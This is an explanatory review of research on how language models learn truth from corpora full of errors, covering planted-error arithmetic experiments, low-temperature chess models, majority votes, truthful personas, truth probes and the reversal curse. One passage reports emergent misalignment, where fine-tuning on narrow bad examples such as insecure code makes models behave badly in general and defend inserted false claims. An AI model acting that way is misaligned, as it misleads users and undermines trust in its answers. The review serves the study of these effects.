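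## Arithmetic and chess corpora full of mistakes

If a corpus answers every question once correctly and once wrongly, the predictor with the lowest log loss gives the correct answer a probability of 50%. Trained models sometimes give it a higher probability. In experiments with planted errors, they did so when the errors followed no pattern, but mostly didn't when the errors all followed the same false rule.

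### Each problem solved twice

In *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) from scratch on mathematics with a known share of mistakes. A revised version, *Truth as a Compression Artifact*, introduced a better measure and withdrew several of the original claims.

The main corpus has 5,000 problems, and each appears once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15. In the random-error corpus, the wrong solution contains a plausible slip that leads to an answer such as 2x + 11, and the slips follow no pattern. In the consistent-error corpus, all wrong solutions to problems of one type apply the same false rule. If the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, the answer is 2x + 5.

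A pair test measures how often a model, shown a problem, gives a higher probability to the correct solution than to a wrong one. A model with 86 million parameters, trained on data with random errors, did so 87.4% of the time.

That figure overstates the model's preference for correct answers. Suppose a problem has ten equally likely slips, and the model can work out the correct answer but can't tell which slip the corpus contains. If it matches frequencies, it gives 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each slip. The correct answer is then ten times as likely as any single slip, so the model scores 100% on the pair test even though it splits its probability evenly between correct and wrong answers. Even a model that gave wrong answers 80% of its probability would score 100%, because each slip would get 8% and the correct answer 20%.

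The revised version therefore adds up the probabilities of all the possible errors:

share = p(correct) / (p(correct) + p(wrong₁) + … + p(wrongₙ))

In the example, the first model's share is 50 / (50 + 10 × 5), or 50%, and the second's is 20%. Frequency matching gives exactly 50%, however many errors are possible. Krestnikov could calculate the share because a program made the errors, so another program could list every error the first program might have made.

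### Random errors and one false rule

Krestnikov also built a corpus in which each problem appears only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution. The table shows the share of correct solutions in both kinds of corpus.

| Parameters | Both solutions, random errors | One solution, random errors | One solution, consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
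| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

When the errors were random, the largest model gave correct solutions a share of about 59% in both corpora. When both solutions were present and the errors were consistent, the correct solutions' share was 48.8%, so the model showed no preference for them. Across all four model sizes, that share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to length, because the false solutions were about half a character shorter on average and a shorter string has fewer points at which its probability can fall. Among solutions of equal length, the range was 46.7% to 49.3%.

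A model that can't do the algebra spreads its probability over many wrong answers, so the low shares in the first column don't show that small models prefer errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a similar corpus with no wrong solutions, where the share should be 100%, the smallest model scored 64% and the largest 99.7%. A share below 50% can therefore result from weak algebra, while a share above 50% does indicate a preference for correct solutions.

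An ideal predictor would not have this preference and would give the correct solution a probability of 50%. A model that gave it 59% on every problem would have a log loss only about 0.024 bits higher per solution, so log loss does little to correct the excess.

Krestnikov's explanation is compression. A few rules generate all the correct solutions, and a network can store those rules once, but it has to store random errors one by one. A consistent false rule is about as short as the true one, so the true rule has no advantage.

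Another experiment suggests that training can favour a simpler rule even when that rule has slightly higher log loss. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small transformers on chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, where numbers wrap around at 97, so −1 becomes 96. In some examples they replaced numbers in the problem or the middle step at random, but kept the original final answer. A model can calculate the answer from the middle step, which takes one operation, or from the problem, which takes two. When errors in the middle step were rare, the models used it even if calculating from the problem would have predicted the answer slightly better. Once the errors passed a threshold, the models ignored the middle step.

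### When errors outnumber correct answers

When the errors in a corpus follow a consistent false rule, models favor whichever answer is more common. Krestnikov measured this in models with 3.5 million parameters using the pair test, which is fair here because each problem has only one wrong answer.

| Share of wrong solutions in the corpus | Pairs in which the model preferred the wrong solution |
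|---|---|
| 50% | 53% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 80% | 90% |

These percentages are shares of pairs, not probabilities. When 60% of the solutions in the corpus are wrong, an ideal predictor would assign the wrong solution a probability of 60% on every problem, and so prefer it in every pair. The small models preferred it less often because they had learned both rules imperfectly.

Random errors have to be much more common to have the same effect. In another set of runs, Krestnikov gave each problem one correct solution and one, two or four random wrong ones. The 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solutions 56%, 45% and 36% of the probability, whereas matching their frequency in the corpus would have given them 50%, 33% and 20%. With four wrong solutions per problem, the model gave most of its probability to wrong answers, but no single wrong answer got much of it. The correct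 solution still scored higher than the wrong one in 76% of pairs.

A text can also contain evidence against a false rule. In the first version of the study, some solutions used a false rule for multiplication to predict 40 items and then reported a count of 50. Even when half of the solutions included such counts, the models showed no clear preference for correct answers on ordinary problems. The false rule was always wrong by a regular amount, so a model could learn the discrepancy as one more rule. Building checks into the tasks worked better, raising the score on the pair test from 47% to 71% in the smallest model and from 51% to 60% in the largest. Krestnikov did not measure the share over all errors for these tasks.

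### Errors that depend on the problem

Errors can vary from problem to problem and still be predictable. Krestnikov tested this with multiplication problems in which one digit from the problem determined which of ten amounts the wrong answer was off by. Models with 474 million parameters gave correct answers a share of about 43%, compared with 55% when errors were random and 50% when they followed a single false rule. When the amount depended on two or three digits, the models learned the pattern less well and the share returned to about 50%.

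This suggests that the correct answer has an advantage partly because wrong answers are unpredictable. But the models still gave the correct answer more probability than the wrong answer that the digit determined, about 65% to 35%, so the 43% share doesn't show that they preferred the false answers. The two corpora also contained different problems, so the models may have been less sure of the correct answers in one of them.

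### What the revision withdrew

The first version made a stronger case for compression. It reported that models preferred correct solutions in 67% of pairs even when 90% of the solutions in the corpus were wrong. It also reported that when each wrong solution used one of several false rules, chosen at random, models preferred correct solutions more often as the number of rules grew. This looked like good evidence for compression, because a longer list of rules takes more bits to describe.

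| Number of false rules | Pair test, first version | Share over all errors, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 84.8% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 88.3% | 38.7% |

The rise came from splitting the wrong answers' probability among more alternatives, as in the example of the ten slips. These models had only 3.5 million parameters, so the share may have fallen because they were too small to do the task well. But in a second series of corpora, which lengthened the false system step by step, the share didn't rise in models with 86 million parameters either. Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference grows with the length of the false system, and now treats compression as one interpretation of the difference between random and consistent errors.

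The second series included an exception to the main result. Its first corpus had a single false rule, yet the correct share was above 50% at every model size, falling from 62.6% in the smallest model to 55.6% in the largest. Correct and false answers were almost equal in length, so length can't explain the exception. A consistent false rule doesn't always cancel the preference for truth, perhaps because some false rules are harder to learn than the true one.

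The result for random errors also depends on the setup. In a larger experiment, with 500,000 training texts and test problems absent from training, an 86-million-parameter model had a share of 45.5%. Only the models with a newer design, Qwen3, at 418 and 474 million parameters, had shares clearly above 50%. A model of similar size with the older design had a share of 51%, which is too close to 50% to be informative.

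All of this evidence comes from short mathematical problems, where true and false answers are easy to list. Krestnikov tried to extend the test to Wikipedia by replacing names with others of the same type, which allowed an average of 2,764 false versions of each passage, but the measure failed. Even models trained on unaltered Wikipedia scored 2% to 6% when they should have scored about 100%, because the many false versions together outweighed the true one.

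### A correct rule under memorised errors

A network can contain the correct rule even when its answers are mostly wrong. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained small networks on addition with numbers that wrap around at 113. They gave each sum one answer, and in the most extreme case 80% of the training answers were wrong, chosen at random from the other 112 numbers. The correct answer appeared 20% of the time and each particular error about 0.7% (80% divided by 112), so the correct answer was 28 times as common as any particular error.

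Large networks memorised the wrong answers, which also made their answers to new sums less accurate. Earlier work had shown that networks can do this kind of addition with regular waves in their weights. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron. The reduced network answered new sums almost perfectly, while the removed part mostly reproduced the memorised errors.

To find the rule, the researchers had to know what it would look like inside the network. Nobody has a formula for what to look for in the case of facts about history or medicine. The researchers also tried a more general method, which sorted neurons into those that implemented the rule and those that stored errors. It helped less because the rule was spread across many neurons.

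Patterned errors do more harm than random ones in ordinary addition too. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes models that learn to add longer numbers by training on their own answers. When the researchers planted errors in those answers, random numbers did less harm than answers with missing or off-by-one digits. The models' own mistakes were mostly patterned.

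### Temperature

Splitting probability among many wrong answers makes the pair test misleading, but it also makes the correct answer easier to find. If the correct answer has a probability of 50% and each of ten wrong answers has 5%, choosing the most probable answer is right every time. This may be why Krestnikov's random-error models also did better when they wrote out solutions themselves. At 86 million parameters, they solved 80% of the differentiation problems and 70% of the factoring problems, compared with 57% and 38% for models trained on consistent errors. Neither kind could do multi-step arithmetic.

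Users can move gradually from sampling answers at random to always taking the most probable one by changing a setting called temperature. If a model gives option x the probability q(x), then at temperature τ the chance of choosing x is

q(x)^(1/τ) / Σ q(y)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all the options y. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures raise them to a higher power, which increases the lead of the largest. Near zero, the model always chooses the most probable option.

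This works like a vote among the people who wrote the corpus. Suppose two chess players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time and blunder 60% of the time. If they make different blunders, a model trained on both assigns a probability of 40% to the best move and 30% to each blunder. If they make the same blunder, the model assigns it 60%. The table shows how often the model then plays the best move.

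| Temperature | Players make different blunders | Players make the same blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 2% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

At low temperature, the model plays better than both players if their mistakes are independent, and worse than both if they share the mistake.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with games from Lichess, a free chess server. They trained three 50-million-parameter models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The training data contained only written moves, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", with no board images or rules. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

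At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on games by players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450 to 1500, and the one trained on games by players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points higher than their opponent should score about 93% of the available points in a match.

At temperature 1, the models did not surpass the best players in their training data. Zhang and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor can't do so if every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position. The predictor's expected result is then the average of the players' results, which can't exceed the best of them. The proof doesn't apply if stronger players supply more of the moves in difficult positions.

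Low temperature helped mainly in a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players' games, it raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. By Stockfish's estimate, the chance of winning rose by only 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. One would expect this if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally blunder.

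The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in the corpus. They say a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy version of one rated 2000. In positions that appeared more than 100 times, they found that moves varied least in the corpus with the 1500 limit. These positions come mostly from openings and endgames, though, and varied moves are not necessarily independent mistakes.

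The models may instead have reached the limit of their ability. The two successful models reached about the same rating despite their different corpora, so 1500 may be roughly the highest rating a model of this size can reach without being given the board position.

An earlier project gives some support to this alternative. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe nine models, each trained on the games of players in a narrow rating band, from 1100 to 1900. They report that every model played above its band, including those trained on players rated well above 1500. They compare the model trained on the 1100 band to a committee of players with that rating, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

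A model that picks the most common move among many players repeats the mistakes they share. According to CSSLab (2020), the research group behind Maia, the Maia models predicted the exact mistake in more than 25% of cases even when a player made a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured. If such blunders were purely random, no model could predict them that well. Anderson and colleagues describe one position in which the models predicted that players would keep making a tempting wrong move until they reached a rating of about 1500. If most players below that level choose the move, a model trained on their games will play it every time at a low temperature.

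### How much a vote can correct

The mathematics of majority votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* reviews many later results. If 101 voters each have a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

Even a modest correlation between errors removes much of this benefit. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for it. If the correlation between any two votes is γ, then n voters are worth

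n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent voters, judged by how much the result of the vote varies. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 voters are worth about 9 independent ones, and no number of voters is worth more than 10. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the share of questions on which a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. More voters cannot reduce it further.

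Votes among current language models have the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, although the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%.

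Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, simulated 100 writers whose errors were independent. Each writer knew a random 20% of the facts about an invented world of people and places, and was wrong about the rest. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on the writers' paragraphs. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but its accuracy stayed close to the writers' own 20% at temperature 1.

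Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real writers often make the same errors, so they ran a second experiment in which writers had specialties and wrote more often about facts they were likely to know. With enough writers, the model became almost perfectly accurate, even when each writer knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. But the errors in this experiment also appear to have been random, so it is weak evidence about shared misconceptions.

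A simple calculation still shows how specialisation could help. Suppose 90 of 100 writers share a misconception and 10 know the truth. If they all write about the subject equally often, 90% of the passages are wrong, and at a low temperature the model repeats the error every time. If the 10 each write about it 20 times as often as each of the others, they produce 200 passages for every 90 wrong ones. The correct answer then appears in 69% of the passages, and the model gives it every time at the same low temperature.

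## Corpora whose writers disagree

A person who writes that the Moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to make other false claims. Errors in real text therefore often cluster, and the opening of a document helps predict how much of the rest will be wrong. A predictor must learn something about the writers as well as their subject to use this pattern.

### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

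Andreas tried this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe a set of statements A, a third believe a different set B, and a third believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author and lists ten statements that the author believes. Nothing in the text identifies the author.

Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles and had it write new ones. Of the new articles, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author and 36% only with a mixed author, close to the equal thirds in the original articles. A probe identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A articles, it wrote A-type statements 89% of the time.

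A predictor can infer the kind of author from a few statements. Suppose A and B are the same size and have no statements in common. An A author always picks a statement from A, while a mixed author does so half the time. The probability of five A statements in a row is then 1 for an A author and 1/32 for a mixed author. Since these two kinds of author are equally common, five A statements in a row make the odds 32 to 1 in favour of an A author, and they rule out a B author. An ideal predictor would then assign a 98.5% probability to the next statement coming from A, up from 50% at the start of the article.

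On the same assumptions, and if each statement is one token, the probe's accuracy was close to the maximum possible. One in 16 mixed articles opens with five statements from the same set and so looks like the work of an A or B author. These articles are 2% of the total, so even the best possible guesser would be right only 98% of the time.

The same articles would have produced the same network if set B were true and set A were false. Andreas argues that we should not expect a model of such a corpus to hold its own beliefs about any statement, because the beliefs belong to the authors it models in each context. A good predictor must continue a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that" the way people who believe this would, however rare and mistaken they are.

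### Questions that invite a popular mistake

When a question gives no clue about who is answering, a predictor has to rely on what people usually write. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested models on questions that people often answer falsely. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high probability under the distribution of the training text. Other errors come from learning that distribution badly. For example, GPT-3 gave the product of 1,241 and 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643. Better prediction should remove such errors but produce more imitative falsehoods.

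The test has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. Within each family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters answered that the mirror will shatter into a million pieces, while the version with 175 billion parameters answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. With a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, the larger model avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, the best result of any model in the main test. A person with internet access did so on 94%.

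The test was somewhat unfair to large models. "No comment" counts as truthful, which helps small models that say little. In producing over half of the questions, Lin and colleagues also discarded any candidate questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right. But larger models also did worse in the GPT-Neo/J family, which was not used in the selection, and when models had to choose between written answers. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, larger models did better. These results are good evidence that the larger models had learned popular errors more thoroughly, and that the form of the questions was not the main problem.

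The trend did not last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM models, with up to 540 billion parameters, on other tasks where larger models had done worse. Averaged over ten of them, scores fell with model size and then rose again. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) cites this work as showing that truthfulness, too, increases again beyond a certain size. However, *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on three of the tasks.

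Scores on the original questions are now hard to interpret. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) notes that such tests assume the model has not seen the questions in training, and these questions have been public since 2021. Their wording can also give answers away. Many rest on a false assumption, so a model can score well by learning to answer "no". *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to remove such cues by having a model write false answers that also contain denials.

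In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested versions of the open model OLMo3 from successive points in its training. They gave each version a list of obviously true or false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", with each claim labelled true or false. The model then had to label claims that sound wrong but are right, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", or common misconceptions, such as "Frogs are reptiles". Judging claims by how plausible they sound fits the labelled examples but gives wrong answers on the new claims.

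The models kept switching between the two ways of judging, even while their scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady. In a related test, where the answers to the example sums happened to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 81% to 0% and returned to 82% within 40 billion tokens of training. Across the tests, larger models avoided the misleading pattern more often, but not reliably. Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow methods compete for a network's limited capacity, and that the most recent training text may determine which one the network uses. If so, a model can learn to recognise a truth that sounds false and still judge by plausibility a little later.

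### Truthful writers as a group

A model might answer questions more truthfully if it could recognise truthful writers and imitate them. No writer is right about everything, so the model would have to identify features shared by writers who are reliable on different subjects. Joshi and colleagues call a group of similar writers a persona. The BBC and *The New York Times*, for instance, share a formal style and many beliefs. According to their persona hypothesis, models infer from the context whether the writer belongs to a truthful group and continue the text as that group would, which they can do only if truthful writers share recognisable features.

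To test the first part, the researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, an early open assistant model, on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. The table shows the share of truthful answers. The last column covers 83 questions from another collection, all about misconceptions.

| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
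| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| Ordinary trivia (TriviaQA) | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| Ordinary web questions (MS MARCO) | 38% | 21% | 49% |

The training and test questions shared no facts. Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality doesn't help a model judge whether one cold day disproves global warming. Training on ordinary trivia and web questions didn't help, so practice at answering questions isn't the explanation either. A quarter of the true answers worked about as well as all of them, which suggests that the model already had most of what it needed.

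The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the model learned to deny whatever a question assumes. Fine-tuning on true answers raised the score on the other collection of misconceptions by only 5 points, less than the margin of error, while fine-tuning on false answers lowered it by 24. The experiment is therefore better evidence that fine-tuning can reduce a model's general truthfulness than that it can increase it.

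To test the second part of the hypothesis, Joshi and colleagues built a simple arithmetic corpus with seven writers and four operations. Every operation has two readings, and the researchers chose one at random to count as true. For one operation, 3 and 2 might give 5 on the true reading (addition) and 1 on the false one (subtraction). Each equation starts with a label for its writer, which ordinary text often lacks. Three writers use all four operations in the corpus, and the other four never use the last operation. The experiment tests what the model predicts when one of those four does use it.

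In one version of the corpus, two of the three complete writers nearly always use the true readings and the third nearly always uses the false ones. A model trained on it predicted true answers on the last operation for a writer who had been truthful on the first three, and false answers for a writer who had been wrong on them. In the other version, each complete writer is truthful on only two operations, with little overlap. A model trained on this version predicted false answers even for the most truthful of the four writers, because the complete writer most similar to that writer used the false reading of the last operation.

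Since the researchers picked the true readings at random, the model couldn't have been responding to truth. It learned that some writers agree with each other across subjects, and it extended the habits of both the true group and the false group to a new operation. Believers in a flat Earth who also share views on vaccines and the Moon landing would form a persona in the same way. Truthful writers have an advantage only if they are more numerous, agree with each other more, or are easier to recognise.

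### Choosing among writers already learned

Joshi and colleagues then probed the arithmetic model's activations just before it wrote an answer. For every writer, one probe recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time, and another recovered the false answer at least 79% of the time. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation never reached 50%. The model seems to compute both answers and then output the one that fits the writer.

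If a predictor infers what kind of writer produced a text, that would explain how a little post-training can change its answers on many subjects at once. Suppose 40% of the people who write about popular myths are careful and get 90% of them right, and the other 60% are careless and get 20% right. Without information about the writer, the predictor puts the probability of a correct answer at 48%. A careful writer is 4.5 times as likely as a careless one to answer correctly, so three correct answers by one writer raise the odds that the writer is careful from 2:3 to about 61:1. The probability that the next answer is correct then rises to 89%. Three wrong answers would lower it to about 20%.

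Fine-tuning adjusts a network's weights in small steps and needn't follow this calculation, but it could have a similar effect by changing which kind of writer the model imitates by default. It would also have a similar limit, because imitating careful writers can't raise accuracy above their 90% and doesn't teach the model facts they don't know.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, measured how deep such changes go. For each of 15 historical figures, such as Darwin, they fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 300 answers in that person's style. The models took on the assigned identities 98% of the time. They then scored statements with a truth probe, scaled so that the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. They also inserted false claims into the model's side of a conversation, asked whether it was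 sure, and counted how often it defended the claims.

| Fine-tuning | Rise in truth score of false claims | Claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Training on a character's values and self-descriptions | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

The character would have believed the claims in the first two rows, such as that a luminous ether carries light. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. The truth score for emergent misalignment is for false claims about historical atrocities and who was responsible for them, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

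The first row fits the idea of choosing among writers, because the model's answers changed far more than the probe's results. The other rows show that some fine-tuning changes the model's internal representations more. *Represented but misread* (2026) also concludes that post-training changes how models use what they represent, though post-training hardly changed the models' answers about diverse facts.

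The effect of fine-tuning also depends on when it happens. Wen and colleagues trained successive versions of OLMo3 on the same insecure code, a standard way to produce emergent misalignment. Some versions became more misaligned and others slightly safer. The researchers suspect that the internal representations fine-tuning draws on, such as that of a bad character, can break down and recover during the original training.

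### One hidden bit for true or false

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can learn to separate true statements from false ones even when the writers have no recognisable style. The theory requires only that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones.

In their artificial corpus, each example has two facts, such as "Paris" as the capital of France and "British" as Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ both answers are correct. Otherwise both are random choices from n possible answers. A predictor that has memorised the correct answers but ignores whether the first one was correct should give the correct second answer a probability of about ρ and share the rest equally among the n answers. For large n, its expected loss on the second answer is

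ρ log 1/ρ + (1 − ρ) log n/(1 − ρ)

A better predictor checks the first answer. If that answer is correct, the second will almost certainly be correct too, at a cost of nearly zero. If it is wrong, the second is a random choice and costs log n. The expected loss is therefore (1 − ρ) log n, and the saving is the difference between the two losses:

H(ρ) = ρ log 1/ρ + (1 − ρ) log 1/(1 − ρ)

This is the binary entropy of ρ, the uncertainty in a yes-or-no variable. It is 1 bit when half of the examples are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are. The saving is smaller if the truth of one fact only roughly predicts the truth of the next.

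Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether false mentions cluster within articles in *MAVEN-Fact* (2024), a collection of articles in which annotators marked whether each event mentioned was real. Of the mentions the annotators were certain about, 2.09% were false. Two mentions from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance.

This only weakly supports the theory. Labels of this kind normally record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that workers called off a strike would contain a false event but no false statement. False mentions also cluster only slightly, with one raising the chance that another is false from 2.1% to 4.3%. By these figures, knowing one label reduces a predictor's uncertainty about the next by about 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.15 bits if the two labels always agreed. The reduction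 could add up over an article, which has about 24 such mentions on average, but would still be far smaller than in the artificial corpus.

In that corpus, small networks learned in two phases. With 512 facts and 99% of the examples true, a network memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 training steps. It then gave the correct second answer a probability near 1 even when the first answer was wrong. After about 7,500 steps, a probe could suddenly separate true examples from false ones. At about the same time, the network began to give the correct second answer a lower probability when the first was wrong, which lowered its loss. The order makes sense, since a network can't detect a wrong answer until it has learned the correct one.

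The researchers traced the mechanism in a simplified network. Its internal codes for a subject and the subject's usual answer partly cancel out, so a true pair leaves a shorter vector (list of numbers) than a false pair. The network then rescales every vector to the same length. After a true pair, this magnifies the rest of the vector, including the part that predicts the next answer, so the prediction becomes more confident.

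The behavior of real models fits the theory. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B sentences about which languages people speak. The correct answer was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the model's activations in the direction that separates true statements from false ones tended to make the correct answer more likely again.

### Truth, style and consensus

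In the artificial corpus, "true" just means the most common answer. If 99% of it gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, the network would treat "Sydney" as true and "Canberra" as false. Ravfogel and colleagues say that by "truth" they mean agreement with the majority of the training data. Joshi and colleagues have a different worry, that the features marking truthful writers in their own results could be superficial, such as a formal style, in which case a well-written falsehood would pass as true.

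Style is the easier explanation to test. The artificial corpus has no style, so the network must have separated true from false some other way. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined datasets that Marks and Tegmark had used to find directions for truth in the activations of real models. A classifier that saw only the wording of the statements did little better than chance on most of these datasets. When trained on size comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, it was right 49% of the time, while probes on two models' activations were right 97%.

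Such probes can still pick up something other than truth. In the same comparison, a probe for a model with 13 billion parameters was trained on statements that one number is larger than another, and was right only 7% of the time on statements that one number is smaller. Accuracy so far below chance suggests that the probe had learned the order of the numbers. The probe for a model with 70 billion parameters scored 55%. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) adds that different kinds of truth may have different directions. Its interventions changed models' confidence but didn't reliably change their answers.

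Consensus is much harder to rule out. The test by Wen and colleagues separates truth from what sounds true, but it may not separate truth from consensus, since people who write about the length of a day on Mercury probably get it right most of the time. The same may hold for many popular myths. Someone who believes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis has little reason to write about it, while someone who has learned that it doesn't may well do so. Reporting bias would then favour the truth, and a model could do well on such questions by matching what people most often write.

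One reply is that facts constrain each other. Ravfogel and colleagues note that if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C, and their artificial corpus has no such links. In a real corpus, a popular error may therefore conflict with many other statements, and a predictor that learned the links could detect the conflict. The arithmetic experiments suggest that this would help more against isolated mistakes than against a consistent false system, which models mostly learned as readily as the true one.

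A more direct test is to change what the training text asserts and see whether this changes what the truth direction marks as true. *Social Priors* (2026) does this with versions of Qwen3-32B, each fine-tuned on texts that describe one of four worlds. The study fitted a probe to the original model using statements about cities and translations, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. If fine-tuning has led a model to represent the world in its texts as true, negating a claim about that world should lower the claim's truth score, and negating a claim about the other worlds should raise it. This happened in all 12 cases the study could test. The probe also still separated ordinary true and false statements well.

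The direction thus seems to follow a model's training text, at least on subjects where little of the model's other knowledge conflicts with that text. Each model was trained on a consistent account of one world, with no majority and minority opinions, so this doesn't show that the direction simply counts opinions.

Old beliefs offer another way to separate truth from consensus, since many writers once agreed on claims now known to be false. After the fine-tuning by Sturgeon and colleagues, false claims that the characters would have believed had an average truth score of 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true statements the characters would also have accepted. The fine-tuning had added only 0.05, so the probe seems to have scored these old beliefs well above the average falsehood from the start, perhaps because so many people had once written them down. The beliefs also cover different subjects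 from the statements that set the scale, which could explain some of the gap. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that such probes may track how likely a statement is to appear in text.

However, modern models have also been trained on the corrections. Several models now exist that were trained only on old text, without them. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7 billion parameters trained on books and other documents from 1700 to 1913. As it should, the model assigns lower probability to descriptions of later events than to descriptions of earlier ones. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained only on historical text are the best at assigning high probability to answers that fit the period, though commercial models write more convincing answers.

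Models trained on historical text also learn the prejudices of its time. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question" in Galicia, the smaller model produced the stock hostile figure of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger model imitated a population study but invented contradictory figures, giving 700,000 foreign Jews in one line and 82,000 in the whole province three lines away. This is a single sample from a leading prompt, but it shows a model reproducing the opinions and authoritative style of its sources without their facts.

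None of this work tests whether a model trained on old text internally separates the false beliefs of its time from the true ones. The ether would be a good test case. Most physicists before 1900 believed in it, but a corpus that runs to 1913 can also include reports of the 1887 experiment that failed to detect it and Einstein's 1905 argument that physics did not need it. A model that followed the majority of its sources would treat the ether as real, while one that gave enough weight to how the evidence fits together might not.

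## The order in which facts are met

Developers usually shuffle a corpus, so training on text up to 1913 might start with Einstein's view of the ether and end with the older textbooks. Training adjusts a model a little at a time and stops before reaching the minimum of the log loss, so the texts that come last can have more influence than the rest, even though their position doesn't make them truer. The order doesn't change the minimum itself, because the total loss over the whole corpus is the same in any order.

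Word order within a sentence matters for a different reason: a language model predicts each word only from the words before it.

### Facts stated in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each of 30 facts appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name before the description. For another 30 facts, the description always came first. These are the results for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters.

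| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Training a model on sentences that put a name before its description did not make the correct name any more likely when the model was given the description. In 11 of 12 runs, the correct name was on average a little less probable than a random name from the dataset, though none of the differences were statistically significant. But models can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so they are capable of the inference.

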